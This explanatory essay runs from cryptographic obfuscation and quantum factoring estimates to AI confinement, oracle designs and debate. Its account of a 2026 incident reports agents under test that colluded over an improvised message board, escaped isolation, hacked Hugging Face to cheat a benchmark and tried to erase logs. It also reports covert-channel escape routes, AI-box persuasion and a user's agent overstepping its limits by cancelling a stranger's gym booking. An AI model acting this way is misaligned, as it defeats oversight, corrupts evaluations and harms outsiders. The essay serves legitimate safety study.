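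Barak and colleagues proved that an obfuscator that meets the weaker definition is about as good as any obfuscator can be, even though the definition doesn't promise to hide anything in particular. If every program that does some job has to contain a secret in plain view, the obfuscated one will too. Suppose someone invents a better obfuscator, B, and adds useless instructions to a program P until it is as long as B's version of P. The two programs do the same job and have the same length, so an attacker can't tell them apart after indistinguishability obfuscation. Obfuscating the padded P therefore reveals no more than obfuscating B's version, which reveals no more than B's version itself.

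In 2013 Amit Sahai and Brent Waters used this guarantee to hide a secret key inside a published program, which gave them the public-key system that Diffie and Hellman had wanted to create with their one-way compiler. For each message, the program stretches a random 128-bit number into a 256-bit string t, uses the key to turn t into a random-looking mask, and outputs t and the masked message. The owner of the key can recompute the mask from t and remove it.

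The security proof changes the system in small steps that no attacker can notice:

1. Replace the t in the message under attack with a truly random 256-bit string. A good stretching method makes the change undetectable.
2. Almost no 256-bit strings are the result of stretching a 128-bit number, so the published program would never produce this t. Replace the program's key with a damaged copy that works for every string except t. The program's outputs don't change, so obfuscation hides the replacement.
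3. The attacker now has only a key that can't compute the mask for t. That mask looks completely random, and so does the masked message.

Sahai, Waters and other cryptographers used this method to build a large share of cryptographic tools, including some that nobody had known how to build. These constructions all needed an efficient obfuscator. Sanjam Garg, Gentry, Halevi, Mariana Raykova, Sahai and Waters had proposed the first candidate earlier in 2013, but its security depended on new and poorly understood mathematics, and attackers broke many later schemes. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai published a construction that is secure if several well-studied problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

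The result came 20 years after the definition, and nobody uses it in a product because it is far too slow. Cryptographers have found it valuable in proofs since 2013, eight years before they had good reason to think it existed. A large quantum computer could also easily solve one of the problems whose difficulty the 2021 construction relies on.

### The quantum computer

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch defined a universal quantum computer, a machine that computes with *qubits*. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a *superposition*, a state that combines both in certain proportions. Describing 300 qubits together can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers. But reading the qubits gives only one ordinary result, so trying every answer at once isn't enough. A useful program has to make the wrong answers cancel out, as waves can, and at the time no one knew of an important problem for which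 this worked.

Peter Shor found one in 1994. His algorithm factors large numbers, which would break RSA, by finding how often a pattern repeats. To factor 15, pick a smaller number such as 7 and look at the remainders of its powers after division by 15. They are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Take half of that, two steps, where the remainder is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. (For larger numbers, one calculates the common divisors of these neighbours and the number to be factored.)

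For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to follow. A quantum computer puts a huge range of powers into superposition, calculates all the remainders together, and then cancels out most of the results that don't reveal the pattern's length. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), a computer-checked version of the mathematics, allows for each attempt to fail up to half the time, so the chance that three attempts all fail is at most one in eight.

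Qubits lose their state easily, and many physicists thought this would make long calculations impossible. Backup copies can't solve the problem, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. From 1995, Shor, Andrew Steane and others showed how to spread one qubit's information across a group of qubits, called a *logical qubit*. As Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* explains, extra qubits are used to check whether neighbouring qubits still match, without reading the information they hold. If the parts are accurate enough, a larger group makes fewer errors.

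Error correction changed the question from whether quantum computers could work in principle to how many resources they would need. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a simplified example for RSA-2048, the common version of RSA that uses a 2,048-bit number. The calculation needs 4,096 logical qubits. If one operation in a thousand goes wrong, each logical qubit needs 729 physical qubits, for a total of about 3 million.

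More careful designs have greatly reduced the estimated number of qubits needed. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) gives fewer than a million qubits and less than a week, and *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) gives 2.66 days with a million. Estimates for other kinds of hardware use even fewer qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) puts RSA-2048 at about 67,000 or 102,000 qubits, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel. The figure in its title is for smaller tasks. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days, but assumes a type of qubit that never suffers one of the two main kinds of error. All of these figures are calculations for machines that nobody has built.

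The machines of late 2026 are much smaller. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 physical qubits, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026). In October, Quantinuum used 73 qubits to make one logical qubit that failed about once in 200,000 rounds of checking, a record low according to *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026). *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that each step up to a larger group of qubits cut errors about 12-fold on average, and that speed is now the constraint. The logical qubit stored information but did no calculation.

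Error correction depends on many small engineering gains, including one made on Helios, which stores each qubit in a barium ion. An ion can slip out of the two states that stand for 0 and 1. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026) describes how the team pushes such ions back. Three rounds of this reduce the share of stray ions by a factor of 6.5.

Other teams have run calculations on more logical qubits with weaker protection. In July IBM (2026) announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits that took about 15 minutes. It used 2,415 operations on pairs of them and 468 "T gates", operations that are hard to protect from errors. Counts of logical qubits aren't directly comparable, though. Infleqtion made 30 from only 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026) points out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that its code detects errors without correcting them.

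*Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* gives a best count of 2,358 logical qubits and just under a billion operations called Toffoli gates for breaking RSA-2048. The number of Toffoli gates is about two million times the number of T gates in IBM's calculation, and each Toffoli gate usually takes several T gates. The gap is still enormous, but both the calculations quantum computers can run and the estimated requirements for breaking RSA-2048 are changing. The estimated number of physical qubits needed has fallen at least 20-fold in seven years.

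Governments began preparing for large quantum computers before any existed. In August 2024 NIST adopted three standards for encryption and signatures that are meant to resist quantum computers, after a public contest that began in 2016. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a large quantum computer exists, so anything that must stay secret for 20 years is already at risk. Replacing encryption in banks, phones and satellites also takes years. Cryptographers could start early because they only had to extend their security definitions to adversaries that can also run quantum algorithms, and they knew from Shor's work what those algorithms could do.

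Two of the three standards rely on lattice problems, from the same branch of mathematics as Gentry's first scheme. No one has proved that these problems are hard for quantum or ordinary computers. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme not based on lattices, in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE had survived nearly five years of NIST's contest. Many systems now combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

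## What did confinement and boxing contribute once there were AI systems to confine?

The theory of confining programs is decades older than any AI that needed confining. It starts with Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which addresses a commercial worry. A customer wants to run someone else's program, which Lampson calls a service, to calculate taxes, for example. The service needs the customer's figures and might secretly pass them to its owner. If it gets the sums wrong, the customer at least has the wrong answers as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no trace.

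Lampson defined the *confinement problem* as running a program so that it cannot pass information to any program except its caller. He wanted a solution that works for any program, so that the customer would not have to read the code. A confined program is allowed to crash if it tries to leak information, as long as the attempt fails.

### Channels and rules

Lampson collected every kind of leak he could think of and sorted them into three groups.

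- *Storage channels* are places where the service can write and another program can read, such as a file in the owner's directory. Some are hard to recognise as storage. If the system lets only one program open a file at a time, the service can hold the file open to signal 1 and close it to signal 0. The owner's program reads the signal by trying to open the file.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the service has to produce anyway. The owner needs a copy of the bill, and a charge of $10.37 instead of $10.36 can carry a message.
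- *Covert channels* exist for some purpose other than communication. The service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program can notice the computer speeding up and slowing down. The signal may be faint, but information theory shows how to get a message through any noisy channel if the sender is patient.

He then looked for rules that would close them all. A confined program must keep no data between one call and the next. Under *total isolation*, it also never calls another program. That would be enough, but the program couldn't even request a file from the operating system, so hardly any useful program could run. *Transitivity* lets the program call others if the customer trusts them or if they are confined too. The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

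*Masking* lets the customer decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. Under *enforcement*, the operating system holds the program to the customer's choices, perhaps by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads to hide its real pattern of work.

All this assumes that someone has found every channel, and Lampson admitted that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. Enforcement could also take a lot of resources, so he offered a less demanding fallback, which was to let some information escape but limit the rate.

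Limiting the rate of a leak protects large secrets more than small ones. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in about four minutes, while a one-terabyte file, roughly the size of a large AI model's weights, would take about 250,000 years.

### Sandboxes and verified kernels

Forty years later, Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013) judged in *The Confinement Problem* that the problem was far from solved, particularly for covert channels. Researchers had found better ways to search for these channels, such as Richard Kemmerer's method, which lists every resource that programs share and every operation that can access it. This gives more assurance than guessing but doesn't guarantee that every channel will be found.

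Timing was the hardest part of confinement. Steven Lipner pointed out that a program can always learn something from a clock unless the clock depends only on that program's own activity, and that programs sharing a processor inevitably slow each other down. A research device called the Keyboard JitterBug recorded what someone typed and leaked it by slightly delaying later keystrokes. The device had no network connection of its own, but anyone watching the timing of the user's network traffic could recover the text.

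Meanwhile, engineers built weaker but usable versions. A *sandbox* gives a program an explicit list of the files and other resources it may access. SELinux, which became part of Linux in 2003, applies such lists to the whole computer, but it does not block covert channels. Crowell and colleagues also thought that only an expert could write a reliable policy for it. HiStar, a research system, closed many storage channels by tracking where information could flow, but left timing channels open.

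A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer in software, so an operating system can run inside it. Companies first valued this as a way to share hardware. Terra, a research design, used it for security by offering "open boxes" for ordinary work and "closed boxes" for sensitive work. The drawback of closed boxes was that users couldn't download even harmless files into them.

The most rigorous work concerned the *kernel*, the core of an operating system, which every other protection relies on. In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in a small kernel called seL4 do what a formal specification requires. Four years later the team proved that seL4, suitably configured, stops information from passing between programs through storage. The proofs don't cover timing, and in 2018 other researchers showed that most modern processors leak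 data through small differences in timing, a flaw they named Spectre.

Nobody has met Lampson's full definition of confinement on a general-purpose computer, but cloud computing depends on weakened versions of it because every large provider runs unrelated customers' programs on the same machines.

### The human gatekeeper

Lampson's definition lets a confined program send any information to its *caller*. That is harmless if the program calculates taxes, but for an AI that can out-argue its users, persuading the caller may be the easiest way to escape.

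Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, turned this worry into a game. One player acts as an AI in a box, the other as a gatekeeper who has resolved not to release it, and they talk by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list in July 2002, reported two games in which he played the AI. He agreed to pay the gatekeeper for holding out: $10 to Nathan Russell in the first game and $20 to David McFadzean in the second. Both let him out, McFadzean after about four hours.

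Readers found this hard to believe. Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible* quotes one who said he could simply type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. Yudkowsky played three more games for higher stakes, won the first, lost the other two and stopped. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player known as Tuxedage reported winning one game in each role and found Yudkowsky's rules lacking in several ways.

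The rules keep the conversations secret because, Yudkowsky explained, people would otherwise read the transcript and decide they wouldn't have been convinced. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* objects that secrecy is contrary to the methods of science. This is a serious objection, because without a transcript nobody can tell whether the winning argument would work on a guard with a real AI and a real job to lose, or only on a volunteer with little at stake. Three wins in five games against self-selected opponents also give no useful estimate of how often guards would fail.

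If the reports are honest, the games show that a human playing the AI can win over some committed people by text alone. But designers can't fix a weakness that nobody will describe. Cryptographers improve their schemes by publishing attacks on each other's work.

### Sealing the world, or the answers

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered putting an AI in a simulated world from which nothing could leak. Researchers would watch how it behaved there before giving it access to the real world. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof simulation is impossible or pointless, because the simulation is useful only if someone observes the AI, and observing it lets information out. A vastly superhuman AI could then work out what to show its observers to get them to release it.

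Confinement also requires that information not leak *in*, since an AI that had read human writing could learn how to manipulate people. Developers abandoned that condition long ago, and today's language models learn from huge collections of human text before anyone tests them.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) answered Chalmers with a stricter protocol, which Yampolskiy hoped might delay harm from the AI. Experts would approve a question only if it had a few possible answers, all of them safe. Suppose doctors have two equally promising cancer treatments, one of which works, and testing each takes three years. They ask the AI which to test first. A lie would delay the cure by three years, and a one-bit answer leaves little room for a hidden message.

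This protocol applies Lampson's fallback to conversation, and the bits add up in the same way. One answer can only choose between two futures people have already judged acceptable, but a thousand answers carry a thousand bits and could greatly change the direction of a research programme. The protocol also gives up most of what makes an AI useful, because it excludes any answer the experts hadn't already thought of.

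### A container for tests

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) called for a less demanding kind of confinement. It was meant for the first research systems with roughly human-level general intelligence, which developers would want to test before trusting.

In one thought experiment, an AI is trained to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to the largest number that fits in memory. A capable AI might find the same bugs, then others in the software that runs the game, and end up running code on a server to get an even higher score. It could do this without any hostility to people, because each escape would raise its score.

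They predicted from such cases that AIs that know they are being tested will usually try to pass, take control of the test environment if they can, and look for security flaws that help. The tests developers use to find out whether an AI is dangerous may therefore be dangerous themselves.

Babcock and colleagues listed what a container for an AI must do. It should block unintended inputs and outputs, and stop the AI from altering the logs that developers rely on. Developers should be able to rerun a test exactly and fully restore the hardware afterwards. The AI should not be able to remove or closely inspect the tripwires that monitor it. Experiments running at the same time must not be able to communicate. Disconnecting the computer from the internet does little to meet most of these requirements, and they knew of no software that met them all. They recommended overlapping layers, so that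 an AI that broke through one would still face another and might set off an alarm in between.

Babcock and colleagues called a measure *light* if it takes developers about as much effort as using a software library, *medium* if it noticeably slows their work and *heavy* if it severely limits what the AI can do, as Yampolskiy's multiple-choice protocol does. They thought AI research in 2016 needed no more than light containment and that researchers were unlikely to adopt anything heavier. A follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), gave advice for intelligent programs "of all levels", which made containment a practical matter for existing systems.

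### An agent with nothing to gain outside

All these proposals assume that the AI may have a reason to get out. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to design an agent that would have no reason to, even if it knew how.

Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The agent chooses its actions only to increase its reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until that reward is final, so gaining power outside the room wouldn't increase its reward.

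The agent also has to *believe* this, and it learns its beliefs from experience. If it suspects that its true reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, it might persuade the operator to go out and arrange for someone to change that number later. If nobody has tampered with the memory before, that theory fits the agent's past observations as well as the correct one does.

Cohen and colleagues handle this through the agent's starting probabilities. The agent considers many possible models of the world, and gives each a weight proportional to

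βˡ

where l is the number of memory cells the model needs during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is ½, a model that needs 20 more cells starts out about a million times less likely. In a model where tampering pays, the agent has to keep track of outside events while the episode is running. A *benign* model, in which the episode's rewards don't depend on anything the agent causes outside during it, can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. It should need less memory.

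The agent plans with the model it considers most likely. The theorem shows that as β approaches 0, the probability that this model eventually becomes and stays benign approaches 1. A separate theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The true world must be among the models the agent considers. To be sure of that, the agent has to consider something like every computable world, so no real computer could run it.
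- Among sufficiently accurate models, harmful ones must need more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is slight. Cohen and colleagues found that high-scoring programs on a public set of test tasks used more memory in larger environments.
- Nobody may tamper with the computer, and nothing may leak from the room while the door is shut. Their room blocks every *known* way for information to travel, so it inherits Lampson's difficulty of listing all the channels.

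The theorem also sets no deadline for "eventually" and doesn't cover the episodes before then. The agent may give the operator a convincing but wrong answer, since the operator rewards answers that seem right. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the error and try again. They underestimate the danger when the answer is a plan that does harm once someone carries it out, even though the agent would gain nothing from the harm.

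The design is useful mainly as a tool for thinking. It combines a box with a limit on the agent's goals, and the proof shows that neither is enough alone.

### Must every box fail?

Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed. Fixing bugs wouldn't answer his argument, because the system would escape by influencing the people who watch the box. Yampolskiy also doubted that secure confinement could last.

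But a box that fails against a superintelligence may still contain a weaker system, and Chalmers expected boxes to help in the early stages. Turchin (2021) called confinement a low-quality solution by itself, but argued that it could stop some treacherous AIs as one of several layers, like the backup systems in a nuclear power plant. AI control researchers take a similar approach, designing procedures meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is uncooperative.

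The weakness in this reply is that developers must know their AI is weak enough for the box to contain, but they find this out by testing it inside the box. In 2026 a company misjudged whether its AI was weak enough.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended most of the agents (its term for working copies of a model) to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they instead communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

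The agents were trying to cheat on the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside a shared internal service. They attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions, and gained access to dozens of its servers and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's own customer data was not affected. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they had read about a public version of the test and wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

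Hugging Face's records show that the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days its three investigators spent at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

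OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, accidentally erasing the messages, and resumed testing. The people in charge of the rebuild didn't know what the messages meant. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

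Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it publicly took responsibility two days later.

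The incident closely fits the 2016 containment paper. Babcock and colleagues had predicted that AIs under test would look for security flaws to help them pass. They had also required that concurrent experiments be unable to communicate, and this requirement failed first. In Lampson's terms, the message board was a storage channel. OpenAI had provided the shared service so that models could install software, and had not treated it as a place to leave messages.

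One part of the confinement, the protection of the logs that graders and monitors see, seems to have worked. OpenAI's technical report describes models trying to erase or alter their own records to hide their cheating, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed those logs.

The AI-box games had focused on a conversation with a gatekeeper, but these agents got out through software while no gatekeeper was watching, and they did not need to persuade a human. The persuasion took place between agents. One stopped because it doubted that it had permission to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents read the message board and refused to join in.

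A short horizon alone wouldn't have prevented it. The agents were trying to do better on their current task, and they could reach the outside world before it ended. Cohen and colleagues' agent has nothing to gain outside its room only because the room stays sealed until the agent's reward is final.

The incident is evidence against expecting boxes to hold every AI system short of superintelligence. OpenAI had tested this box, and the models got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The incident can't confirm that a superintelligence would escape from any box, because these models are not superintelligent.

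The break-in is weaker evidence against boxes as one layer of protection among several, because OpenAI had left other layers off during these tests, including the monitors that read its models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software used in its products can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and it made the first estimate after using hindsight to improve its monitors. An earlier alert would also have had to reach someone who understood it, which didn't happen in May.

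OpenAI stopped the test, shut down the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. It now requires high-risk code written by models to run in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network isolation. It monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

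The technical report advises that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", much as Babcock and colleagues advised ten years earlier. The new measures go well beyond what Babcock and colleagues called light containment. OpenAI says the work has brought significant costs and delays to its research, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

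## What became of the question-answering oracle AI?

A developer who doesn't trust a box to contain an AI can also limit the AI to answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with naming such a system. The main early study is Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which defines an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions.

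An oracle is attractive because people decide what to do with its answers. An AI that runs a laboratory can start a dangerous experiment by itself, while an oracle can only recommend one, and its owners can check the advice, ask again or ignore it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

One danger is that an oracle could use its answers to get people to do what it can't do itself. It could recommend a machine whose real purpose its owners don't understand, or persuade them to connect the oracle to the internet. Another danger is a badly specified goal, because an oracle needs a standard for choosing between answers, and accuracy, the obvious one, can go wrong. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail this month. If the oracle publicly answers yes, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it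 answers no, they don't, and the bank survives. Either answer comes true, so a reward for accuracy gives the oracle no reason to prefer the harmless one. A reader commenting on the 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* added that an oracle might steer people toward later asking questions it can answer accurately.

An honest oracle would also give its owners great power. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that building one oracle would suggest that others can be built, and that advice meant for defence can help someone attack.

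### An answer that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs that would be safe even if the oracle were arbitrarily intelligent. They assumed that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would then always give such an answer. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer would remove that incentive, but also any incentive to be helpful.

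Their *counterfactual oracle* is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer:

1. The oracle writes an answer.
2. Occasionally, say one time in 100, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, scores the answer and gives the oracle its reward.
3. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

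The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². This rule makes it best to report the honest average. If a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a forecast of 6 loses 4 points on average and a forecast of 8 loses 8.

Suppose the profit will certainly be 6 if nobody sees a forecast. A forecast of 6 loses no points, while a forecast of 10 loses 16 in the 1% of cases that are scored, or 0.16 on average. In the other 99%, the oracle gets 0 whatever it writes, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

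Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to do this for 26 fictional companies. Whenever people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For the company that would have made 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the network learned to forecast 6. Publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8, which made the forecast wrong. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after people read its forecasts would have forecast 10.5, the only number that would still be correct after publication (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

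The design has practical limits too. The automatic system must be able to find out the truth, so the oracle can say whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The owners must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then base its answer on what people would do with the second oracle's answer. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if one answer in 100 is erased, it needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 lessons.

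*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposed a version in which no answer is actually erased. The oracle plans its answer using a model of a world in which nobody reads it, but the real answer always reaches its readers. This suits warnings, since people who ask about future risks usually want to use the answer to prevent them.

All this assumes that the oracle pursues the reward as written, but training may not produce one that does. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the safest oracle would ignore every effect of its predictions, but that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to make it more likely. A commenter in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* also doubted that the design would prevent all manipulation, or that adding it to other kinds of AI would help.

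### An answer from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, may choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. Yampolskiy's multiple-choice protocol had a similar restriction, and the 2017 paper added rules for the reward.

Suppose the list contains four companies, and the question is which one's shares will do best next week. The reward could be

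R = (4 − r) / 3

where r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. Picking the best company earns 1, the second ⅔, the third ⅓ and the worst 0. The oracle would earn more by escaping, but no answer on the list lets it escape.

An oracle must be designed to maximize only its reward for the current question. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Two oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the owners trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second. If they can only check the full answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message, and both gain if the message gets them released.

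People always read these answers, so self-fulfilling prophecies are possible again. For example, investors might buy shares in the company the oracle picks and push up their price. The design works best when publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is right.

Neither design allows the long discussions that people use to clarify what they mean. *Contest*, an announcement offering $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, describes this limit as a trade-off for their safety. The chatbots that companies released a few years later followed neither design. They hold long conversations, and companies train them partly on which answers readers approve of.

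### Tools and agents

Some people thought the oracle seemed dangerous because it was imagined as an agent. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the institute where Yudkowsky worked for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the example of Google Maps, which plans routes better than a person but has no goal of its own (reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*). He imagined a far more capable AI working the same way. It would predict the results of many possible actions, score them by what the user wanted, and display the best one without carrying it out.

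The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded that it had not clearly answered this point in writing. Yudkowsky then replied at length, arguing that no program can check every possible action, so the plan it recommends depends on how it searches. He also argued that a program able to solve hard scientific problems would need a very powerful search, and that people often couldn't check the result. If the program recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might have to take it on trust.

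Asking for plans that people understand creates another difficulty, because the program must then choose its wording by predicting how people will react. Yudkowsky adapted a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will certainly die soon, so he gives up and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

He also doubted that tools were the natural form for software. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver. A systems administrator commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he would first write a program that answered a question and then, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression". In 2016, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* developed this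 into a general argument. It argued that agents are worth more because they don't have to wait for a person, and that an AI that can choose what to compute and what data to learn from will also become more capable.

Language models were first used as chatbots that answered questions, and later as agents. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could answer in text and do little else. Turning such a model into an agent takes only a short program that prompts the model for a command, runs it, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. Developers were doing this within months, and companies later trained models to complete whole tasks with tools. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes this move from chatbots that answer questions one step at a time to agents that receive a goal and work out how to achieve it.

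In one of their cases, an Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. The man, now third, told it to undo the change, but it couldn't.

Karnofsky was right that a broadly capable AI could begin as a tool, and the early chatbots were more general than most people on either side expected. But the systems administrator better predicted what happened next. People deliberately turned language models into agents because agents saved them work, without the models having to manipulate them into it.

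### Two debaters and a judge

Someone who uses an AI only for advice still has to judge answers they couldn't have worked out themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge. Each system is rewarded only if the judge picks its side, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. In their example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that a faster passport service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand, because the debaters raise the issue.

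The proposal adapts interactive proofs, with two competing debaters in place of the prover. Working alone, a judge limited to polynomial time can solve problems in P, and it can handle NP if an AI supplies a solution to check. With two debaters who both play perfectly, the judge can handle every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is possible because the judge reads only one path through a huge tree of arguments, trusting each debater to have chosen its strongest reply at every step. If each debater has two possible replies at every step, a 50-step debate has about 10¹⁵ possible paths.

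Irving and his colleagues tested a simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small program, saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of the digits from random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. Language-model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

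Perfect play is a strong assumption, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to exploit it. Suppose the debater claims that a huge number has no factors, and divides the argument into a million steps, each of which covers one range of numbers and claims it contains no factor. The opponent may know this is false, because quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. But pointing to a false step means factoring the number, which may be infeasible. (In this case the judge could run the quick test too, but many arguments have no such shortcut.)

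In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol that reduces the problem. One debater still breaks the claim into steps, but the other only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true. The first debater can then dispute one estimate, and the debate continues on that step. In the factoring example, the opponent could give every step a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The dishonest debater can't show that any one estimate is wrong, and a million such doubts together are enough to discredit the argument.

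They proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that honest arguments are *stable*, meaning that small changes to the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. A separate 2025 paper by researchers including Irving, now at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketched a full safety argument based on debate for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The argument depends on four claims: that the AI has become good at debating, that debating well means it is mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The proofs about debate mainly support the second claim.

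### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

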